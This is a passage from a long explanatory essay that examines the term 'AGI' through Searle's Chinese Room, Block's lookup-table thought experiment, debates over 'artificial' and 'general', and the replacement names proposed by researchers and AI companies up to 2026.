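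If Searle is right, there is a real difference for a separate name to mark. His own terms, "strong AI" and "weak AI", can't name it because they refer to claims, not kinds of machine. Searle's weak AI is the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds, but other writers use the phrase differently. The encyclopedia article on AI uses it for the view that machines can act intelligently, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* uses it for the view that computers only simulate thought.

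The most common objection is the systems reply, which concedes that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system, including him, the rule book and the scratch paper, does. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

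That last step seems to assume what it should prove. The man says no when asked in English whether he understands Chinese, but when the question is in Chinese, the answer that comes back is yes. Searle treats the English answer as decisive, which is what defenders of the systems reply dispute. But he is right that they can't credit the system with understanding because it passes the Turing test, since the argument is about whether that test is any good.

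The example is also hard to imagine. A language model with a trillion stored numbers does roughly a trillion multiplications to produce one word, if it uses all of them. A man doing one multiplication per second would need more than 30,000 years per word, so it's hard to trust anyone's hunch about what he would or wouldn't understand.

Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that another machine might think too if it had the brain's causal powers. On his view, a new name would have to separate machines that have those powers from machines that merely run a program, and nobody could tell which name applied to a machine by talking to it.

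### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that does less to produce its answers than the man in Searle's room. People could type only so many different conversations in an hour, so in principle a very large team could list them all. The team picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it can continue this way for the whole hour.

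The machine responds sensibly to anything a judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. Giving the machine a body wouldn't change this. A robot's cameras could turn everything it sees into pictures made of dots, and there are finitely many such pictures, so the team could in principle catalogue what the robot should do in every situation. Block's objection therefore still applies to Harnad's robot, even if the Chinese Room argument may not.

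Block considers the objection that he is merely giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black against one and White against the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. People who discover the trick feel that they were wrong about Jones, not that anybody has redefined "genius", because the ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for performances that only echo someone else's.

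He also borrows a later idea of Putnam's about words such as "gold". A lump of metal can pass for gold in everyday life and turn out not to be gold. If "intelligent" works like this, people could think for years that a machine was intelligent and then discover that it wasn't. This idea is in some tension with Putnam's 1964 position, although his question then was about consciousness.

Block's argument only rules out intelligence in machines that repeat replies somebody else worked out, and "lookup table" is a good name for those. He doesn't require a thinker to be like a human inside. He imagines Martians who make films that people enjoy and write for human journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from human minds. Refusing to call them intelligent, he argues, would be "crude human chauvinism".

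*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine isn't intelligent but blames its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. For example, it might go wrong when asked about this morning's news. Block answered that the team that built the machine could have it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, or could keep updating its tapes. But if the fault does lie in the behaviour, a good enough examiner could find it, and the machine would not count against Turing's approach.

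### How long the tape would be

A rough calculation shows how far Block's machine is from anything that people could build. Suppose that its vocabulary is 10,000 words, and consider only remarks of 20 words. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible strings is:

10,000^20 = (10^4)^20 = 10^80

This is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each atom would have to store the reply to one string, and together they would cover only the first remark.

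Most of these strings are gibberish, so the figure is too high for sensible conversation. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives:

(10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 conversations

Block also describes a smaller machine, for which the team writes just one reply to each remark. The number of possibilities then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences and falls to (10^15)^50, or 10^750. If these entries were divided among all the atoms in the universe, each atom would have to store 10^670 of them. Block suggests holding the conversation in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, but even that vocabulary allows about 4 × 10^58 strings of 20 words.

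Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and if that claim is part of the concept, it must hold for imaginary machines as well as real ones. He adds, more playfully, that in a universe with infinitely divisible matter, the tapes might fit inside a head and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording.

This is a fair reply for a philosopher who wants a definition of intelligence, but it's a poor reason to change everyday vocabulary. People need names for things they might otherwise confuse, and nobody will ever confuse a person with a machine too big to fit in the universe. The same arithmetic shows that a real machine that can keep up an hour of unrestricted conversation can't be looking up complete replies, so it must be composing them from something far more compact. A language model with a trillion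 (10^12) stored numbers has room to memorize some passages but hardly any of the conversations it might have.

Someone could therefore define intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly without storing such a vast number of possibilities. Block points out that anyone who does this concedes his argument, because the definition adds a condition about what happens inside the machine. He is right, but the concession matters little, since every machine that anyone could build to pass a long test would meet the condition.

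In a short test, a machine that only has to do as well as most people doesn't need a perfect reply to everything, because people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Block thought that a fairly small stock of conversations, plus tricks like those in Weizenbaum's chatbot, might be enough. The chatbot's tricks alone fooled about a quarter of Jones and Bergen's judges in five minutes. The shorter the conversation, the more likely it is that simple techniques explain a pass.

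None of this answers Searle's argument, because the man in his room also follows rules to work out each reply instead of using a lookup table.

### Artificial flowers and synthetic diamonds

Part of the trouble is that the word "artificial" has two senses. An artificial flower isn't a flower, but artificial light really is light. People use "artificial diamond" for both glass imitations and real diamonds made in a factory. The jewellery trade distinguishes imitation diamonds, which only look like diamonds, from synthetic ones, which are the same crystal of carbon that miners dig up. In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, the philosopher John Haugeland suggested that "synthetic intelligence" would be a more accurate name for the field, because researchers were trying to create real intelligence. Goertzel prefers the same phrase.

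A reader asked AskPhilosophers (2011), a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, when a computer that works exactly like a human brain stops being artificial. Saul Traiger replied that "artificial" describes where the intelligence came from, and that artificial and natural things are both real. On this reading, the computer would always be artificial but no less intelligent for it.

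If a machine can do everything a person can do, in the same way, the word "artificial" already marks the one difference everybody agrees on, which is its origin. But even origin is hard to pin down. Turing wanted to allow his engineers every technique while excluding "men born in the usual manner". He joked about requiring all the engineers to be of one sex, then noticed that someone might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell. He would have admired the feat without calling it "constructing a thinking machine". In the end he allowed only digital computers. The encyclopedia article describes artificial things as "made, not grown", but developers of language models set a program to learn from text and then find out what it can do, and they sometimes say that they grow their models.

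Whether "artificial" means "fake" may also depend on the ability in question. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, even if the music is no good, as the computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* Most of the abilities in definitions of AGI are like composing. A proof that a machine finds is a proof, and a translation that it makes is a translation, so "artificial" means "man-made" when applied to these skills. It may or may not mean "fake" when applied to feelings, which could be more like the storm, because someone can imitate pain without being in pain.

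The ambiguity of "artificial" is useful because someone who agrees with Searle and someone who agrees with Turing can both call the remote colleague an artificial general intelligence. "Synthetic intelligence", as Haugeland meant it, isn't neutral between them because it implies that the intelligence is genuine. Not everyone would understand it that way, though, since synthetic leather isn't leather.

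### Names for the resemblance itself

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass for human "counterfeit people", a label based on their resemblance to humans rather than their general ability. He compared them to counterfeit money, which harms everyone who uses money by making real notes harder to trust, and expected them to make conversation harder to trust too. He wanted heavy penalties for making them and proposed a hidden mark, like the pattern that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes.

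The label "counterfeit people" applies to machines that are passed off as people, whether or not they have minds. Dennett, one of Searle's most persistent critics, thought that a machine with the right organization could have a mind. Toy money isn't counterfeit, because nobody passes it off as real. A company could therefore turn a counterfeit person into an ordinary chatbot by telling users what it is, as the disclosure laws require, without altering the program.

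Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in August 2025 about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning a system with all the outward signs of consciousness. The features he listed included fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, and claims to have experiences and a sense of self. He thought developers could build such a system within two or three years with existing methods, but that they shouldn't. He worried that many people would be so convinced it was conscious that they would campaign for its rights.

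Strictly speaking, "seemingly conscious" leaves open whether the machine is conscious, but most people take "seemingly" to mean "not really". If such a machine turned out to be conscious, the label would be true but badly misleading. Harnad's nine artificial friends show the problem with both labels, because calling them "counterfeit people" or "seemingly conscious" would already go some way towards taking away their civil rights.

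These labels can't replace "AGI", since a machine can resemble a person without being as capable as one, and the other way round.

### Doing without the word

*Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes a way to find out whether a dispute is only about words. It starts from an example by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Two people could therefore disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel while agreeing about how both of them moved.

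Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything that was part of the original argument. If they don't, the dispute was verbal.

Suppose a person and a machine work for the same company and, over a year, receive identical messages and send identical replies. One manager says the machine is an AGI and doesn't need any other name. Another says it merely behaves like a person and should have a name that reflects this. Now suppose neither manager can use the word "AGI", or "intelligent", which would restart the same argument. They agree about the transcripts, the quality of the work and who built the machine, but they may still disagree about three things.

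| What they may still disagree about | Why the transcripts don't settle it | What might |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine produces its replies | Different mechanisms can give the same replies | Looking inside it, or asking it something new |
| Whether it is conscious | People disagree about whether behaviour is enough evidence, and whether there is a fact to find | Nothing that everybody accepts |
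| Whether it would be wrong to switch it off | The answer may depend on what the machine feels, and on moral views | Agreement about consciousness would help |

The disagreement about mechanism is the most practical, and evidence can resolve it. The transcripts only cover the past, so two systems could match for a year and then respond differently when a customer asks something nobody has asked before. A manager who knew how the machine worked would have a better idea of what to trust it with. Block had to imagine a machine that gives a sensible reply to every possible remark, because otherwise his opponents could have waited for it to make a mistake.

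If the managers disagree about consciousness, they may find it harder to say what they disagree about. If the second manager says that the machine isn't conscious, and the first asks what this means, the second can say that it feels nothing, or that there is nothing it is like to be the machine, but she can't say much more. Chalmers doesn't treat such disputes as verbal. He thinks that some concepts may be "bedrock", meaning that nobody can explain them in simpler terms, and consciousness is a plausible example. Putnam would say that whether the machine is conscious is a decision the managers haven't yet made, and Searle that it is a matter of fact, which the program can't settle. Turing might ask the second manager how she knows that the human employee is conscious. None of these answers depends on the term "AGI".

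Moral status depends partly on consciousness, since a machine that feels nothing can't suffer. The reader who wrote to AskPhilosophers asked when it becomes wrong to unplug a computer, and thought the answer depended on emotion. The encyclopedia article on AI notes that only sentient beings can suffer pain, but that being betrayed is a harm that requires reason. So even if the two managers agreed that the machine felt nothing, one might think the company could wrong it by breaking a promise, and the other might find this absurd. Putnam would probably reverse the order of these questions. In his view, people first decide whether to accept robots as members of their community, and only then can they find out whether a particular robot is conscious, the same way they find out about each other.

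The managers' argument about the name is therefore only about words, but their underlying disagreements are substantive. Either manager could already describe the machine in ordinary words, as a program that does the job as well as a person, works out its replies by a certain method, and may or may not feel anything. A single name covering all of this would have to imply either that the machine has feelings or that it doesn't. The company selling it could use a name that implied feelings to win customers' affection, or one that implied none to avoid the question.

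## Proposals to replace or drop the term

People who want to replace or drop the term "AGI" usually find it too vague, and most are not concerned with whether machines have minds. Some object to the word "general", and others would rather name a machine for its effect on the world than for its likeness to a person.

### Naming the milestone

Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was below human level in most respects, but it was general in a way that earlier systems weren't, so the old contrast with narrow AI was no longer very informative. She says people coined "general-purpose AI" instead of dropping "AGI", and treated the two as if they were totally different things.

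She accepts fuzzy words such as "love" and "justice", which work as long as listeners understand roughly what is meant. "AGI" worked this way while AI was far from meeting any definition of it. Now one speaker may mean OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with a few tools, another an AI that could run civilization without people, and a third a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain.

Toner finds that people mainly use the term for two purposes. One is to predict that life will change drastically after a certain point, and she wants them to name that point and say why it matters. For example, AI that could do all AI research might improve itself faster and faster, and AI as adaptable as people could cause irreversible job losses. AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer need humans, and if AI were conscious, people ought to treat it differently. The other purpose is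 to say that AI still has a long way to go. For that she accepts "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but still far beyond current AI.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to the destination of a road trip, which becomes more ambiguous as the travellers get close. This doesn't show that the destination was incoherent. A family driving a thousand miles to Chicago can easily say where it is going. Ten miles out, whether it has arrived depends on whether "Chicago" means the suburbs, the city limits or the hotel.

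Toner could accept all of this, since she thinks the word used to work. Her advice is roughly to do what a driver does ten miles from Chicago, which is to stop following signs for the city and look for a street address. The comparison is less reassuring if the meanings of AGI are far apart. Everything that anyone calls Chicago lies within a few dozen miles, a small part of the trip, but the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey forecast a 69-year gap between the automation of all tasks and the automation of all occupations, about as long as the field of AI has existed. If Legg's forecasts are right and machines meet most of the definitions within a decade, Irving's comparison will seem apt, and the word will have caused trouble only briefly.

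Toner's milestones are more specific than "AGI", but some are no easier to test. A company could, however, check whether it had automated AI research by leaving the work to the machines and seeing whether progress slowed. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* reports that OpenAI has set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. "Intern-level" still doesn't specify which humans are the standard, because some interns need an hour of help a week and others an hour a day.

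"As adaptable as humans" is close to Chollet's definition of AGI and has the same difficulties. Self-sufficiency has a clear test, which is whether the machines would keep going if all the people vanished, but nobody can run it. Testers could only try parts of it, such as leaving a power station or a chip factory without staff. People don't even agree on what would count as evidence of consciousness.

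Ajeya Cotra complains that dry phrases like "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over. Toner therefore suggests that those who expect a radical transformation should describe it vividly, for instance as a world whose energy output grows tenfold every year. One advantage of this milestone is that nobody could miss it. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, so four years of such growth would take its energy use to 200,000 trillion watts, more than the roughly 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight that reach Earth. But most people who talk about AGI need a word for something much less dramatic.

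Her hope for "superintelligence" may not last either. One reader replied that strange and misleading definitions of the word were already appearing. Some systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so in parts of mathematics the word is already starting to describe something less distant.

### Whether people are general

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He would object even if everybody agreed what the term meant. LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people say "general" when they mean human-level, but that human intelligence is highly specialized. He argues that people feel general only because they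 can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve.

His favourite example is chess. People can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves as a computer does, so he says "we suck" at it. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that in a February 2026 talk he added route planning and solving equations as examples, and described his own goal as "human-level intelligence". *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) had already argued that researchers were wrong to treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing.

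Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every possible environment. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any calculation, and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On the chess example, he said that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but it is amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

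LeCun and three co-authors replied at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. They say Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

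Hassabis and LeCun both use an extreme meaning of "general". Hassabis's is too broad, because an ordinary laptop could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and few people would call it generally intelligent. LeCun's is so strict that nothing could satisfy it. A general store is still general even though it doesn't sell everything. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a similar reply from LeCun's critics, that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a machine such as a calculator.

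Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, it states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the last. There are eight possible strings, and each opening pair occurs in two of them, once followed by 0 and once by 1. Any rule the program follows will therefore be right for exactly four strings. It can do better only if some strings are more common than others and its rule suits the common ones.

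The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a machine that is best at every possible problem. But it averages over all problems, giving those with no pattern as much weight as cooking or law, and the world is full of patterns. A machine could be good at everything people want done without contradicting the theorem.

The paper requires a definition of AGI to be consistent, to describe a machine that could in principle be built, and to provide a way to measure progress. It rejects seven definitions on these grounds, though it counts OpenAI's twice, for two different faults. Four fail for inconsistency, mostly because they call something general that covers only what humans do or what earns money. This is a fault in the name rather than the definition, and "human-level AI" would mostly fix it. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a whole field's goal matters. They consider imitating people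 far too modest an aim, and argue that researchers who think of people as general may adopt it.

One proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), meaning a system that could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. Its proponents would measure such a system by how fast it learns. They argue that a checklist of skills is hopeless because there will always be more skills to check.

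Measuring learning speed doesn't quite fit the definition of SAI. Suppose one system learns to translate contracts tolerably in a day and never improves, while another takes a month but becomes better than any human translator. The first learns faster, but only the second does what SAI requires, so a tester would have to set a required skill level before timing the systems. As with Chollet's measure, the tester would also have to account for what each system already knew. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "useful" undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possible meanings. They also describe the human tasks inconsistently, as "anything important" in their summary and "any task" in the formal definition.

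SAI is meant to replace "general", but a system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would be broader than most definitions of AGI require. The paper says that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry, but SAI still requires a system that could learn to do either. The paper also argues that SAI points towards particular techniques, including the "world models" that LeCun's company builds, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. It argues that language models are unlikely to achieve SAI, since each word a model writes may be wrong and the errors build up. With a 1% chance of a fatal error per step, a model would complete 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. That calculation assumes that the model never notices a mistake and corrects it, but the models of 2026 often do.

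### Naming the effect

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition does not compare machines with people, so a system that could only design cheap power plants and cure diseases might qualify. A machine that could do everything a person can would not qualify if every government had banned it.

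A term defined by AI's effects on the world suits people who care about those effects, but it is hard to apply until they have happened. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. Someone looking at a motor in 1890 had no way to tell whether it met such a definition. Whether a technology meets it depends on law, prices and how quickly companies reorganize, as well as on the technology itself. Even afterwards the evidence may be disputed because, according to Toner, some of the people who have thought most about the subject expect huge changes that economic statistics might not show.

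Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". He has always disliked "AGI", according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?*, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has called it outdated. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

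Engineers can easily check several parts of Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", such as the number of copies, their speed and how long a system works without help. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is harder to check, since laureates differ from one another and mostly excel in one field. The name is the weak part, because "powerful" is even vaguer than "general". When people repeat the name without the essay, as they did when they quoted his forecast that powerful AI might arrive by 2027, listeners can't tell what it means.

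### At least human in everything

Goertzel (2007) said he disliked the term "human-level intelligence". In 2023 he proposed "human-capable AGI" instead, for a general intelligence at least as capable as people in every major aspect of human intelligence and possibly vastly better in most of them. He admits that the name is ugly, and it hasn't caught on.

"Human-capable" is more accurate than "human-level", and it deals with jaggedness by setting a minimum for each ability. A system ten times as good as a person at nine abilities but slightly worse at the tenth wouldn't be human-capable, despite its high average. Hendrycks and colleagues also set a minimum for each ability by requiring full marks on all ten. Whether a system counts as human-capable depends on the list of major aspects, which the name doesn't supply. Legg's "minimal AGI" and Mollick's "Jagged AGI" also refine the term by adding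 an adjective, though with different standards.

Goertzel keeps "AGI" for a category wider than human-level AI, so a machine could be generally intelligent in its own way without being able to do everything people can. He isn't much bothered that the term lacks a crisp definition, since biologists study viruses without having one for life.

He also suggests calling language models "closed-scope" instead of "narrow". They can do a wider range of tasks than any one person, but he thinks they are limited to the kinds of task that people had already put on the internet when the models were trained. Humans keep adding tasks that nobody could have done a century earlier. The distinction is useful because it separates how much a system can do from whether it can go beyond its training. But "closed-scope" no longer describes language models well, since systems built on them have now produced new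 mathematics.

### Superintelligence as a brand

Companies have mostly replaced "AGI" with a more ambitious term, "superintelligence", qualified by an adjective. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg had committed Meta to "building full general intelligence". In July 2025 he wrote instead of "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. That November, Suleyman announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. In 2023 he had proposed "artificial capable intelligence" for AI that can carry out a complicated goal with little supervision, as his money-making test requires. Safe Superintelligence,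 founded in 2024, uses a similar phrase as its company name.

Adjectives such as "personal" and "humanist" describe whom a machine would serve or how its makers would control it, but not what it would be able to do. "Personal superintelligence" is therefore as vague about ability as "superintelligence", and a chatbot from 2023 could also have been personal or humanist. The adjectives do have meaning, since an AI that takes orders from its user differs from one that takes orders from a company. But they mainly show customers how one company's plans differ from another's.

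OpenAI has wavered on the term. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. That August, around the time of GPT-5's disappointing launch, he called AGI "not a super-useful term". On a later podcast, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence. He suggested defining it as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with AI's help, as president of the United States or as head of a large company or laboratory.

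In April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI, on subjects such as prosperity and resilience. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described them as less concerned with AGI than the 2018 charter. But the company's mission statement, which it had cut from several sentences to one, was still about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, as Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) shows. Another note that year, by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, repeated the commitment, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

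Days before OpenAI released Astra, Altman reportedly complained that AGI was poorly defined and called it "an irrelevant marketing term". Greg Brockman then ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he presented this as his personal belief and left users to judge Astra for themselves. At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" now that no contract depended on the term.

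Altman and Brockman may simply disagree, and people can use a word they dislike. But a company can't easily abandon the central term of its mission statement, and a spiritual concept is convenient because no test can disprove it. Siegler concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) lists three standards that people have used for AGI at OpenAI: economically valuable work, $100 billion in profits, and Brockman's own judgement.

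Other executives have turned against the term. Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff called AGI marketing "hypnosis", and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella dismissed self-declared achievements of AGI as "benchmark hacking". Gizmodo suspected that they were backing away because language models couldn't reach the goal, and wondered whether the industry would stop talking about AGI in 2026. Within months of that article, the heads of two large companies announced that AGI had arrived.

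Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Goldman that Altman had disowned the term to avoid regulation. He compared this to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Changing the name would do little to help companies avoid existing laws, because the European and Californian rules on the largest models depend on computing power. It might still make new laws less likely, if legislators stopped hearing that companies meant to build machines that outperform people.

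### Dropping the goal as well

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper with 16 authors, argues that the field should give up the goal rather than rename it. One reason it gives is that a shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers who all say they are working on AGI may be working towards quite different things, and outsiders may assume that a system does something it doesn't.

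They also argue that vague goals make for bad science, because a researcher who sets out to show progress towards AGI can find some reading of almost any result that supports the claim. "Generality" alone has at least eight meanings in the field, including the variety of a system's tasks, the variety of its data, and success on tasks it hasn't seen. They call the habit of putting off decisions about what generality means "generality debt", after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves with a quick fix.

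They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and give users, other disciplines and the people AI affects more say in choosing them. They illustrate the danger of funding only one approach by pointing out that most of the field neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be wrong. The same history also supports the people who worked on AGI, because they were the neglected minority in the 2000s and a field that welcomed many goals would have had to make room for theirs.

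The paper considers the reply that better definitions would be enough, and concedes that it can't rule this out. It answers in part that people want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. If the field must have one overall goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is worthier than AGI but no more specific, and almost any AI company would claim to have it already.

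The case is weakest in its claim that aiming at breadth distracts researchers from useful work, because general systems have turned out to be good at specific things. The same kind of language model now writes software, helps with legal contracts and finds proofs, and nobody had to choose those goals separately. This doesn't show that anyone needed the word "AGI", since companies could have built the models to sell a useful product.

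*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the term's vagueness helps companies raise money. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts longer because it promises a transformation too far in the future for anyone to check. A company that promises a technology for everything can change its plans and keep its investors, whereas a company whose insulin doesn't work fails visibly.

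The idea that companies rename their goal because investors reward large, distant promises fits some of the renaming rather well. When people began to ask whether AGI had arrived, Altman suggested moving on to superintelligence, which is further off. The idea fits the announcements of September 2026 less well, because others can compare a claim that AGI is here with what the machines do now. The companies have also since delivered much of what they promised. If investors reward large, distant promises, they will presumably do so under any name.

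### The names compared

The table leaves out the names for machines that resemble people. Its last two rows are milestones that Toner suggests naming instead of AGI.

| Name | What it picks out | Whether it can be tested | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | AI that matches people in what it can do | Yes, once someone chooses the people and the tasks | Which people, and whether a machine far above them at most things still counts |
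| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | AI that can learn to beat people at any task, and learn useful tasks they can't do | Partly, by timing how fast it learns | What is useful, and how skilled it must become |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Only after the change | How to compare two revolutions, and how much is due to AI |
| Powerful AI | A system that fits Amodei's description | Mostly: speed, copies and length of unsupervised work | "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", and everything else if the description is missing |
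| Artificial capable intelligence | AI that achieves complicated goals with little supervision | Yes, for any one goal | How much success at one goal says about others |
| Human-capable AGI | General intelligence at or above human level in every major aspect | Yes, with an agreed list | Which aspects are major |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than people in most or all respects | Partly, one field at a time | How far above people, and in how many fields |
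| Personal superintelligence | Superintelligence that serves individual users | No more than superintelligence | The same, and how much control users would have |
| Humanist superintelligence | Superintelligence that stays within limits and serves people | Its limits, in part | The same, and which people it serves when they disagree |
| Fully automated AI research | AI that does AI research without human help | Yes, if a company lets it try | How good and how fast the research must be |
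| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could keep itself going without people | Only in parts | How long it would have to last |
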